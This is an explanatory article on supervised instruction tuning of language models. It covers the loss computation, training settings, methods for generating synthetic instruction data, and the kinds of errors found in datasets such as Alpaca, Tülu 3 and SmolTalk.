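# Practical difficulties of supervised instruction tuning: dataset cleanliness, task formatting and fine-tuning stability

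## What is supervised instruction tuning, and how does one training run work?

Supervised instruction tuning takes a base language model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text, and trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Given the line "Name the capital of Australia", a base model may well continue with "Name the capital of Austria", since quiz sheets on the web look like that. After instruction tuning, it will usually answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that next-token training gives a model broad knowledge of the world but does not ensure that it follows a user's request, which is why developers add instruction tuning.

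Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, though the field uses the term more loosely. The conference tutorial *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also counts preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as parts of instruction tuning. Unlike SFT, which gives the model answers to copy, those two methods use comparisons or scores of answers.

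### One example, from text to weight update

A training example can have three parts, such as the instruction "Name the capital of the country.", the input "Australia" and the response "Canberra." Some instructions, like "Write a haiku about rain", need no input.

The training code first formats the example with a chat template, a fixed layout of markers and text that turns a conversation into the token sequence a model reads. The template places, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction and input, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker that ends the response. Developers often reserve a single token for each marker. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reassigned six unused vocabulary slots to such tokens, so the model did not have to grow.

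A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for every model but the smallest. Suppose the response comes out as three tokens: "Canberra", the full stop and the end marker. The end marker is worth training on because the model has to learn when to stop.

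Next comes the loss mask, the rule that decides which tokens of an example the model has to predict. Normally the prompt gets a 0 and the response a 1, so the model reads "Australia" but training does not push it to produce "Australia". With agents, which call tools and read the results, the mask has more to sort out. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it should keep the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and drop tool results and page content, because training on those teaches the model to make them up. (Some researchers count the instruction tokens too, a variant that Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tested.)

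The model now computes, at each position of the response, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It does this with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, whatever it would have written itself. The loss for the example is

L = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y the response, |y| the number of tokens in the response and yₜ the token at position t. In words: take the probability the model gave to each correct token, take the negative logarithm, and average. With made-up probabilities, the Canberra example looks like this.

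| Correct token | Probability p | −log p | Slope (p − 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | 1.609 | −0.267 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.067 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.167 |

The middle column sums to about 2.526, and a third of that is 0.842. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

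The last column shows where the learning comes from. Before it produces probabilities, the model gives each vocabulary token a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is (p − 1)/|y|. For every other token it is p/|y|. Training moves against the slope, so the score of "Canberra" gets the largest push upwards, and the full stop, which the model already expected, gets hardly any. If the base model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 in the first position, the slope there is +0.20 and its score goes down. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these slopes back through the network to every trainable weight, and the optimizer changes each weight a little. If the three probabilities then stood at 0.30, 0.85 and 0.60, the loss would have dropped to 0.626. (A real step usually moves them much less.)

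A run averages the loss over many responses at once, and the averaging method determines how much each response counts. If a batch contains the Canberra example and a 3,000-token response whose mean loss is 0.300, averaging over all tokens gives 0.301, so the short answer barely affects the result. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two, gives 0.571. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, recommends dividing by the total number of tokens to avoid length bias, but that still gives each response a weight proportional to its length. NVIDIA's engineers report in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that they ran into this problem when a single stage of SFT made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. They recovered the performance by training first with the average over tokens and then, in a second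 stage, with the average over conversations.

### The settings of a run

A step is one weight update, the batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), one epoch took about 3,000 steps at a batch size of 128, or roughly 384,000 examples. Many developers pack short examples into one long sequence, so a reported batch size can understate the number of examples per step. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from NVIDIA, reports a batch size of 32 packed sequences of up to 524,288 tokens each. By the report's conversion, each sequence holds about 91 original records on average, so one step covers nearly 3,000.

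Researchers don't agree on how many epochs to train for. The LLMON researchers ran three, while NVIDIA's team found that about one and a half worked best for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the best number seemed to depend on the teacher model, which writes the training responses. An earlier NVIDIA model had mostly stopped improving at reasoning after one epoch on responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving for several epochs on responses from Kimi K3. NVIDIA guesses that a smaller model takes longer to learn from Kimi K3's denser reasoning. That may be right, but the student model changed along with the teacher, so the comparison can't confirm it.

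The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Values around 0.00001 are common for full fine-tuning. The researchers who counted 3,000 steps above tried four values from 0.000001 to 0.001 before picking one. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. For *SimCT* (2026), researchers trained every configuration five times with different seeds, which is more repeats than most large runs get.

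Validation loss is the average prediction error on examples held out of training, in nats per token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checked it every 25 steps. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts someone else's good answers, which is only indirect evidence about the answers the model will write itself.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, mainly to save memory. Han and colleagues write the adapted weight matrix as W₀ + BA, where the original matrix W₀ is d by k, B is d by r, A is r by k, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78 per cent as many.

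### From rewritten datasets to the pipelines of 2026

The method took shape in 2021, when three projects turned the many existing labelled datasets for tasks such as translation, summarising and question answering into instructions. Natural Instructions reused the written guidelines that crowdworkers had followed to build such datasets. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the BigScience collaboration, used templates that reworded each record as a request with an answer. All three projects tested their models on kinds of task absent from training and found that the instructions helped. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022, and instead used demonstrations, written by people, of good answers to the sort of prompt that users send. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human comparisons of the model's outputs. Han and colleagues now classify instruction data by whether it comes from human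 writing, the output of a stronger model, or a model's own improved output, as in Self-Instruct.

Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of the work, alongside SFT. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes both objectives. SFT raises the probability of a given response, while reinforcement learning lets the model write its own response and raises the expected score from a reward function. A reward function that checks the capital would accept both "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra.", whereas SFT trains the model towards the one wording in the dataset.

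SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3 Super went through SFT on more than seven million examples and then three stages of reinforcement learning: on tasks with checkable answers, on software engineering, and on human preferences. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, uses SFT to establish how the model responds and reinforcement learning to improve it in single domains such as mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies both steps separately to each of a set of specialist models, then trains a single new model to match more than ten of these specialists on text that the new model generated itself.

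The order is not fixed, however. *Limite 1B* (2026) placed two short SFT stages among its reinforcement learning runs, on the view that SFT introduces abilities and reinforcement learning sharpens them. In November 2026 the K2-Horizon team put SFT at the very end for its largest model. It trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, identified what the merged model still did badly, such as working inside unfamiliar agent software, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of those things. The SFT covered 330 billion tokens, about seventy times the size of the LLMON training set, and took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training (everything after the long runs of next-token training). Two mid-sized models in the family had SFT but no reinforcement learning.

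### Where the difficulties enter

The loss doesn't measure whether a response is true. Suppose the response in the dataset is "Sydney" instead of "Canberra." The slopes change sign, so the update raises the score of "Sydney" and lowers that of "Canberra," teaching the mistake as readily as it would have taught the fact. An error in the response that the model has to reproduce is called target-side noise. A typo in the input, such as "Austrlia," is input-side noise, and the model still trains on the right answer. How much either kind affects a finished model is a separate question, and developers do not always remove errors. The K2-Horizon team trained on all its demonstrations, right and wrong, for the first 280 billion tokens of that final stage, and used only the correct ones for the last 50 billion.

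A model's answers can depend on the wording of the prompt and on the chat template. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is the seat of Australia's government?" have the same answer, but the model reads different tokens and assigns different probabilities, so it may answer only one correctly. Using different templates in training and in use can also make answers worse, as can mixing two formats in one dataset. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describes training on some responses with long written-out reasoning and some without. The long responses can dominate training, and the model may then reason at length even when the prompt tells it not to. SK Telecom's data had about thirteen tokens in responses with reasoning for every token in responses without it, and its engineers relied on paired examples to keep the two formats distinct.

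The training steps introduce instability. The random seed determines whether the Canberra example arrives in step 3 or step 2,900 and which other examples share its batch. With LoRA, it also sets the initial values of the new matrices. Because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one, two runs with different seeds end with different weights even on identical data, and one model may output "Canberra" where the other outputs "Sydney".

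The hard part is getting the responses. A person can look up and write "Canberra." in a few seconds, but many examples are far harder. In Nemotron 3 Super's set of web-search demonstrations, the average example has 12 tool calls, with reasoning in between. Even at one example a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 58 years to write the seven million examples used to train the model. NVIDIA had other language models write most of them.

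## How is instruction data produced in large amounts, and what does that cost?

Developers began using language models to write most of their training responses only after 2022. Before that, they reused existing datasets or asked people to write new examples, and many open collections still contain both kinds of data.

### Templates and people

Reusing existing labeled datasets is the cheapest method because someone has already paid for the labels. With templates like those used in FLAN and T0, a few days of writing can produce hundreds of thousands of examples. But these examples cover only the tasks researchers chose to study, many of which are classification tasks with one-word answers, whereas users ask for emails, plans and code.

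Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from the T0 data and another on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, the enlarged successor of Natural Instructions. On 119 research tasks held out from that second collection, the two copies scored 37.9 and 49.5 for word overlap with the reference answers, against 6.8 for GPT-3 before tuning. The researchers then wrote 252 instructions closer to everyday use and graded the responses by hand. Here both copies lost by a wide margin to a third, which had learned from instructions generated by GPT-3. (The graders were authors of the paper, but they saw the responses in random order and without the models' names.)

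Recycled data such as FLAN can still improve reasoning. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI added one dataset at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples. Adding FLAN raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, from 29.5 to 35.0, but left the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model grades chat responses, unchanged at 5.8. Adding WildChat instead, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the AlpacaEval score to 19.2 but the BIG-Bench Hard score only to 30.7.

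People can write the emails and plans that old datasets lack. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and used about 13,000 prompts in the supervised stage. In 2023 the software company Databricks collected 15,000 examples for its Dolly model from more than 5,000 employees. The volunteer project OpenAssistant gathered 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, from more than 13,500 people. OpenAI gave no price per demonstration, and the other two projects relied on staff time and donated work, so the cost per example is hard to determine. As a rough guide, if a writer takes ten minutes per example and earns $20 an hour, a million examples would cost $3.3 million before checking. Wang and colleagues point out that writers tend to choose popular kinds of task, which limits the range of the data, and that a hard task needs a writer who can solve it.

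Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used human writing as training data without commissioning much of it. They took existing web text as the responses and had a model write an instruction that each text might answer. The model then selected the best pairs for the next round of training. After two rounds, their version of Meta's LLaMA model beat all other LLaMA-based models on the Alpaca leaderboard, excluding those trained on a stronger model's outputs. One advantage of this method is that a model's poor guess ends up in the instruction, while the response used for training is text written by a person.

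### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 model, which had no instruction tuning, to generate instructions and responses, and then tuned the same model on them.

Self-Instruct began with 175 seed tasks written by the researchers and their labmates, each with an instruction and one worked example. For each request, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and put them in a numbered list. GPT-3 then continued the list from "Task 9", which is something base models do well.

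GPT-3 next classified each new instruction as a classification task or not, guided by 31 labelled examples in the prompt. For most tasks, the model then wrote an input first and the response second. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the model therefore wrote the possible class labels first and then an input to fit each one.

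A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has c words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2c/(m + n). "Name the capital of the country" and "Name the currency of the country" share five of their six words, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter rejects the second even though it is a different task. "State which city governs the given nation" shares only "the" with the first instruction and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the filter accepts it even though it is the same task in different words.

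Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, exact duplicates, and identical inputs with conflicting responses. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the average response was 19 words long. OpenAI charged about $600 for the generation, or about three quarters of a cent per example. At two cents per thousand tokens, that bought 30 million tokens, about ten for every word kept. The extra tokens presumably went to the sample tasks repeated in each prompt and to rejected text. Fine-tuning cost another $338.

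One author then checked 200 random instructions, each with one example. The instruction described a valid task in 92 per cent of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79 per cent, and the response was correct and acceptable in 58 per cent. All three were valid in 54 per cent. The margin of error is about seven points either way, and there was only one reviewer, but GPT-3 was clearly much better at inventing tasks than at carrying them out.

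Even so, training on this data raised GPT-3's score on the research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just below the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Wang and colleagues think this worked because most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right. On the 252 everyday instructions, adding more of the same data helped little after about 16,000 instructions, but improving the responses helped more. When the researchers had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the responses, the model trained on them outperformed the original by 10 per cent.

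Stanford's Alpaca project made that substitution standard practice in 2023. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how Alpaca used the Self-Instruct procedure but took its queries and responses from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and many also contained errors.

### Evol-Instruct, personas and Magpie

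Instructions made this way tend to be easy and to resemble one another. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University introduced Evol-Instruct with their WizardLM model in 2023 to make the instructions harder. The method uses ChatGPT to rewrite existing instructions, which came from Alpaca in the original work. Some rewrites add a constraint, require more steps of reasoning or complicate the input. Others ask for a new and rarer task in the same field. "Name the capital of the country" might become "Name three countries that have moved their capital since 1950, and explain why each did so". Four rounds of rewriting produced 250,000 instructions after failed rewrites were removed. The teacher model also has to answer the harder instructions, and the method does not improve its ability to do so.

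Persona prompting is a way to make generated data more varied. A model asked a thousand times to "create a coding problem" will keep returning to a few themes. In *Tülu 3*, another open project led by the Allen Institute, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) put a different character into each prompt, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks. They drew on about 250,000 such descriptions from Persona Hub, a public collection. GPT-4o wrote the problems and the maths solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

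The project also used personas to produce instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. It started from 33 handwritten samples covering 25 types of constraint, and ended with 29,980 examples. When the team removed all its persona data from training, the score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. That is a very large effect, although the generated instructions used IFEval's own list of constraint types. Elsewhere the data mattered less. The MATH benchmark fell from 31.5 to 30.1, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, rose slightly from 76.2 to 76.8. (The accompanying text counts GSM8K among the scores that fell.)

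Magpie, from 2024, needs neither seed tasks nor personas. The developer gives an instruction-tuned model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The most likely continuation is a user's message, so the model writes one. The developer then gives that message back to the model as an ordinary prompt and collects the response. The Magpie researchers extracted four million pairs from Meta's Llama 3 this way and kept 300,000. The method requires control over the raw token sequence, which a company selling access through an interface may not allow. It also yields the requests that one model is most likely to generate, which may not match what real users send. SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million examples for small models, contains three-turn conversations from an extended version of Magpie, according to *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025),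 an audit of SmolTalk and the Tülu 3 data.

### Tülu 3: from 23.3 million prompts to 939,344 examples

Tülu 3 combined nearly all of these sources, and Lambert and colleagues published the counts. They began with 23,327,961 candidate prompts and used 939,344 for SFT, or 4 per cent. The share is so low mainly because 21,972,791 of the candidates came from a single synthetic maths collection, OpenMathInstruct 2, from which they took 50,000. They kept about two thirds of the candidates from other sources.

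The team first read through public datasets one by one, looking at their variety, origin and licence. For each skill, such as mathematics, it then looked for the data mix that gave the best possible score, regardless of the effect on other skills. It combined these mixes and then, in rounds, added data for weak skills, shrank oversized datasets and deleted examples that overlapped with test questions. The deletions lowered performance slightly, as one would expect if some of the earlier gains had come from contamination.

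The team generally kept responses written by people or leading models. They used GPT-4o to write new ones for prompts that had no response or only one from a weaker model. The persona sets contained 284,919 examples, 30 per cent of the final mix. FLAN contributed 89,982. OpenAssistant and No Robots, a set of 9,500 examples by expert writers, together made up less than 2 per cent.

Training on the finished mix cost far less than making it. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours, which comes to $480 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The 70-billion-parameter model needed 3,200 GPU-hours. Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the mix and found that the average score kept improving up to the full size. But scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, got worse as the data grew.

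### Teacher choice and answer checking in the newer collections

From 2025 the responses became much longer, because developers wanted models to write out their reasoning before answering. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists a filtered SFT set of 871,000 examples with 7.23 billion tokens, or about 8,300 tokens per example. Paying people to write a million responses of that length would cost too much for any project.

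*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public study of how to generate such data. It reports more than 1,000 experiments, which changed one stage of the process at a time. A typical experiment generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. If all the runs had been that size, they would have used over 30 million examples, about 25 times the 1.2 million in the finished dataset, OpenThoughts3.

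Guha and colleagues found that it mattered little whether a model or people wrote the questions. For mathematics questions, the best model-written set gave an average maths score of 58.8 and the best human-written set gave 58.5, but individual collections differed a great deal. Using one or two good collections also worked better than using many. For code questions, the average score over all subjects was 41.3 with the top two collections and 36.4 with the top sixteen. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute found that each dataset it tested helped on at least one benchmark, and it kept a portion of them all. The two findings are compatible, since Guha and colleagues scored only mathematics, code and science, while the Allen Institute also wanted a model that could chat, refuse dangerous requests and follow formatting rules.

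In the *OpenThoughts* experiments, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 was larger, was the usual teacher at the time, and outscored it by 9 points on a coding benchmark, 8 on graduate-level science questions and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Switching to QwQ-32B raised the student's average score by 1.9 points when the training questions were about code and by 2.6 when they were about maths. With the maths questions, the student's maths score rose from 64.8 to 71.6, but its code score fell from 14.9 to 10.9. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) justifies its choice of DeepSeek-V3.2 by the model's strong results on the target benchmark. Benchmark results are a reasonable way to shortlist teachers, but the *OpenThoughts* result suggests that the only sure test is to train a student on each candidate's outputs.

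Guha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from filtering out doubtful answers. For each filter, they generated 63,200 answers, applied the filter and trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. In mathematics, the average score was 41.6 with a random half, 40.0 with a half verified by GPT and 41.9 with all 63,200. Some filters did better in code and science, but none clearly beat keeping everything, so OpenThoughts3 uses no answer filter and instead takes 16 answers to each question. Filtering for correctness may not help because it removes the hardest questions first, since the teacher gets those wrong most often.

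Most other teams check the generated answers anyway. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), a teacher model wrote five solutions to each problem, and a verifier model compared every final answer with a reference. For the code in Dolci, the data collection behind Olmo 3, the Allen Institute collected up to 16 responses per prompt and ran them against tests written by GPT-4.1. Its own experiments offer only weak support for this checking. When it replaced the OpenThoughts code in a trial mix with the tested code, the average score fell from 39.2 to 36.9, although one coding benchmark rose by three points while another fell by five. The prompts also changed, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the checking.

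| Collection | Described in | Examples | Main teachers | Check on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | Guha and colleagues | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | None |
| Dolci Think (for the 7B model) | *Olmo 3* | 2.27 million | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | Tests for code, rules for constraints |
| Dolci Instruct | *Olmo 3* | 2.15 million | GPT-4.1 and others | Same filters as Dolci Think |
| Final set of checked solutions | *Closing the Data Loop* | 459,600 | AM-Thinking-v1 | Verifier model with reference answers |

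NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports more than 18 million training samples. The company decided how much of each dataset to include by estimating how much data a model needed to reach its best result on that task alone. It filtered out malformed tool calls and reasoning that repeats the same phrases, because it found such repetition to be a strong sign of a bad example.

### Does imitation pass on ability, or only style?

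A student model learns to reproduce everything in the teacher's response, including its tone and layout. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a student also acquires the teacher's ability. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, extra imitation data improved results little or not at all unless it closely resembled the test. Starting from a better base model helped far more. The researchers concluded that their models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

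Later work supports the point about base models. Lambert and colleagues trained several models on the same Tülu 3 mix. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and a Qwen model with extra mathematics in its earlier training scored 56.4. Removing all the maths data from the mix lowered Llama's score by 8 points. Switching from Llama to either Qwen model therefore changed the score two to three times as much as removing the maths data.

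The results for reasoning models are harder to reconcile with the 2023 conclusion. Guha and colleagues report four generations of models with 7 billion parameters, trained on datasets that grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the models scored 12.7, 25.3, 38.7 and 53.3 per cent. A confident style doesn't raise the score on such a test. The researchers also kept that competition out of their experiments until they had settled the recipe, so they had not tuned the data to it. Written-out working may make the difference, since it gives the student model a method it can reuse as well as an answer. The quantity of text has also changed, with the *Step 3.5 Flash* set nearly fifty times the size of the largest one that Gudibande and colleagues used. However, the training questions were also competition-style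 mathematics, and Gudibande and colleagues had acknowledged that imitation works close to the training data.

Training a model to imitate a stronger one can also stop helping. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute took a model that had finished SFT and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B. The student's average on the chosen benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and it got worse on every benchmark, even though the teacher averaged 83.2. The team suspects that these responses were weaker than the ones the student had already seen. When the team instead paired each response with a much worse one from a tiny model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two, its average rose to 72.9.

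### Where generation works badly

Developers can automatically check whether a response is correct only if they have something to check it against. In Dolci Think, about 930,000 of the 2.27 million examples come from sets where the developers kept only responses that had passed a test of correctness, such as running the code or counting the paragraphs. For chat and safety prompts, which have no such test, the Allen Institute generated responses with DeepSeek-R1 and relied on general filters for problems such as repetition and unfinished reasoning. These filters would not catch advice that is plausible but wrong.

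Tool use has a similar problem, because real tools are slow to connect and run. The Allen Institute recorded 29,200 sessions with real search and scientific-literature tools, covering 11 functions. It then used GPT models to generate 200,000 more sessions, including the user's requests and the tools' replies, covering 42,600 functions. The simulated sessions were more varied but simpler. Only 24 per cent needed several tool calls for one request, against 76 per cent of the real web-search sessions. Simulated tools also fail only in the ways that the model writing their replies generates.

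Languages other than English get little of this data. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the Tülu 3 mix and 99 per cent of SmolTalk is in English. For other languages, Tülu 3 and Dolci rely mainly on Aya, a multilingual collection written largely by volunteers. For Dolci Think, the Allen Institute had DeepSeek-R1 write new responses to Aya's prompts. Wang and colleagues warned in 2022 that generated data would probably help most with whatever was already common in a model's original training text. So when a language has little text online, the teacher model writes it poorly, and few developers can read the results to check them.

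A student model learns a teacher model's habits along with its answers. NVIDIA's audits found that some teachers' reasoning occasionally contained nationalistic narratives, so the company deletes examples that match patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". The Allen Institute removes mentions of other developers, which could otherwise teach Olmo to identify itself as another developer's model. These keyword filters catch only the phrases that someone thought to list, and a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that looks harmless.

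Licences can also restrict how generated data is used. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason Databricks had its own employees write Dolly's data. Lambert and colleagues traced the origin of each public dataset and left out ShareGPT, a popular set of conversations that people had posted online without agreeing to their use in training. They also rejected a newer dataset because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT. Open-weight teachers can have licence conditions too. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose examples came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset has to meet the requirements of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, even if they have never run either teacher.

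## What errors do instruction datasets contain, and how much harm do they do?

Large instruction datasets contain mistakes because nobody reads every example before using them. Some mistakes come from the people and models that wrote the responses, and others from the scripts that merged, converted or copied the records. In this table, the examples marked "Alpaca" come from Stanford's 2023 dataset, and the rest are constructed.

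| Defect | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" with the response "Sydney." | Constructed |
| Impossible instruction | A request for a logo that represents the word "courage", with the response "No Output" | Alpaca |
| Unclear instruction | "A train travels for three hours. How far does it go?" with the response "180 km." | Constructed |
| Empty response | A request for the area of a rectangle of 4 cm by 5 cm, with a blank response | Alpaca |
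| Merged instructions | "Name the capital of France. Write a haiku about rain." with the response "Paris." | Constructed |
| Misused field | The word "noinput" in an input field that should be blank | Alpaca |
| Contradictory answers | "Is a tomato a fruit?" with "Yes." in one example and "No." in another | Constructed |
| Inconsistent style | One-word answers to some factual questions and three paragraphs for others | Constructed |
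| Duplicate | The same haiku request and the same haiku, 40 times | Constructed |
| Contamination | A question from a maths benchmark with the names changed | Constructed |

For mathematics, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) divide the errors more finely. A question can be badly worded, lack a condition, contradict itself or describe something unrealistic. An answer can have errors of expression, logic or computation. In their collection, 52 per cent of the faulty answers have a logic error, such as a wrong method or a forgotten case, and only 10 per cent are merely badly expressed. Logic errors make checking harder because a script can redo a calculation, but finding a wrong method takes a person or system able to solve the problem.

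Contradictory answers are easy to miss because each one can look fine alone. Suppose 70 examples answer "Yes" to the tomato question and 30 answer "No". The average loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, so training moves the model towards that proportion. Software that picks the most probable token will then always answer "Yes", while software that samples according to the probabilities will answer "No" about 30% of the time. Inconsistent style has the same effect. If half the answers to factual questions are one word long, half are three paragraphs long, and nothing in the prompts tells them apart, the model becomes about equally likely to give either length.

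Duplicates mainly distort the weighting of examples. An example that appears 40 times counts 40 times as much as one that appears once, and the model trains on it 120 times over three epochs. Reworded copies are harder to find than exact ones.

Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or near copies of them. Even when the answers are good, contamination makes test scores less reliable, because a high score may come from the model having memorized the test.

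### Alpaca's errors

Alpaca is a useful historical case because many people trained on it and its errors are public. In March 2023, the month Alpaca was released, Gene Ruebsamen started a project to clean it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists the problems the project found and fixed.

The first error on the list is invented content. Many of Alpaca's instructions referred to material on the internet, such as an article to summarise. The OpenAI model that wrote the responses could not open web pages, so it made up the content. These examples train a model to write fluent summaries of documents it has not read.

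The copy of the card on Hugging Face gives examples of several other faults. Some responses were blank, including the response to an instruction about a rectangle whose area is 20 square centimetres. Some descriptions of code lacked the code itself. Where an instruction needed no input, the input field sometimes held the words "No input", "noinput" or a version in angle brackets. SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned by gururise*, a short description of the project, also lists merged instructions and incorrect answers.

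These faults should differ in how much harm they do. The stray "noinput" is in the prompt, where the loss mask keeps the model from learning to write it. The blank response is worse. If the training code doesn't drop the example, the end marker is the only token left in the response, so the example only trains the model to stop before it has answered. The logo request trains the model to print "No Output", when a useful response would explain that it can only write text.

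The web links also show how an error can spread from the input to the training target, because the teacher model received a bad instruction and wrote a bad response to it. In most experiments on damaged instructions, researchers instead start with a good response and damage the instruction afterwards.

### An audit of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk

Newer collections are too large to check by hand, so auditors use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the examples. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label all of the Tülu 3 SFT mix and SmolTalk. For each example, the judge identified the type of task, estimated its difficulty and rated the prompt on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent". It gave no usable label for 2 to 3 per cent of the examples, which left 911,782 from Tülu 3 and 1,024,791 from SmolTalk.

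| Rating of the prompt | Tülu 3 (%) | SmolTalk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| Good | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Average | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Poor | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Very poor | 5.0 | 4.6 |

More than 80 per cent of the prompts in both collections therefore rated good or excellent, and about 10 per cent rated poor or very poor. For Tülu 3, that 10 per cent is about 101,000 prompts. (The SmolTalk counts behind these shares add up to only about 307,000, so they may describe a part of the collection.)

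The poor ratings are concentrated in certain kinds of task. In Tülu 3, the judge rated 96 per cent of the maths prompts excellent, but it put 28 per cent of advice requests and 39 per cent of brainstorming requests in the bottom two classes. It also put 26.5 per cent of multi-turn conversations in those classes, compared with about 10 per cent of single-turn ones.

Djuhera and colleagues graded the responses separately. For single questions, they scored each response with a smaller model trained for that purpose, then subtracted the score of another model's response to the same prompt. The results closely followed prompt quality. Most responses to excellent prompts scored between +1 and +5, and most responses to very poor prompts scored between −11 and −7. This fits the pattern in Alpaca, where bad instructions lead to bad responses, but a scoring model that takes both prompt and response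 as input may also give a decent response a lower score because of its prompt.

The Llama judge scored each longer conversation as a whole, from 0 to 5. It gave about 90 per cent of them a 5, so the scores hardly separate good conversations from bad ones.

Some of the judge's low ratings are questionable too. One conversation, in which the model was asked to imitate the cartoon character Johnny Bravo, was rated poor partly because of the spelling "Jhonny" and partly because the assistant's turn came first, but the imitation itself was consistent and scored 5. The choice of judge also changes the result. On samples of 30,000 examples from each collection, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rated far more prompts excellent than Llama did. Djuhera and colleagues preferred Llama's ratings because they considered the wider spread more realistic. It may be, but it isn't evidence that the individual ratings are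 right.

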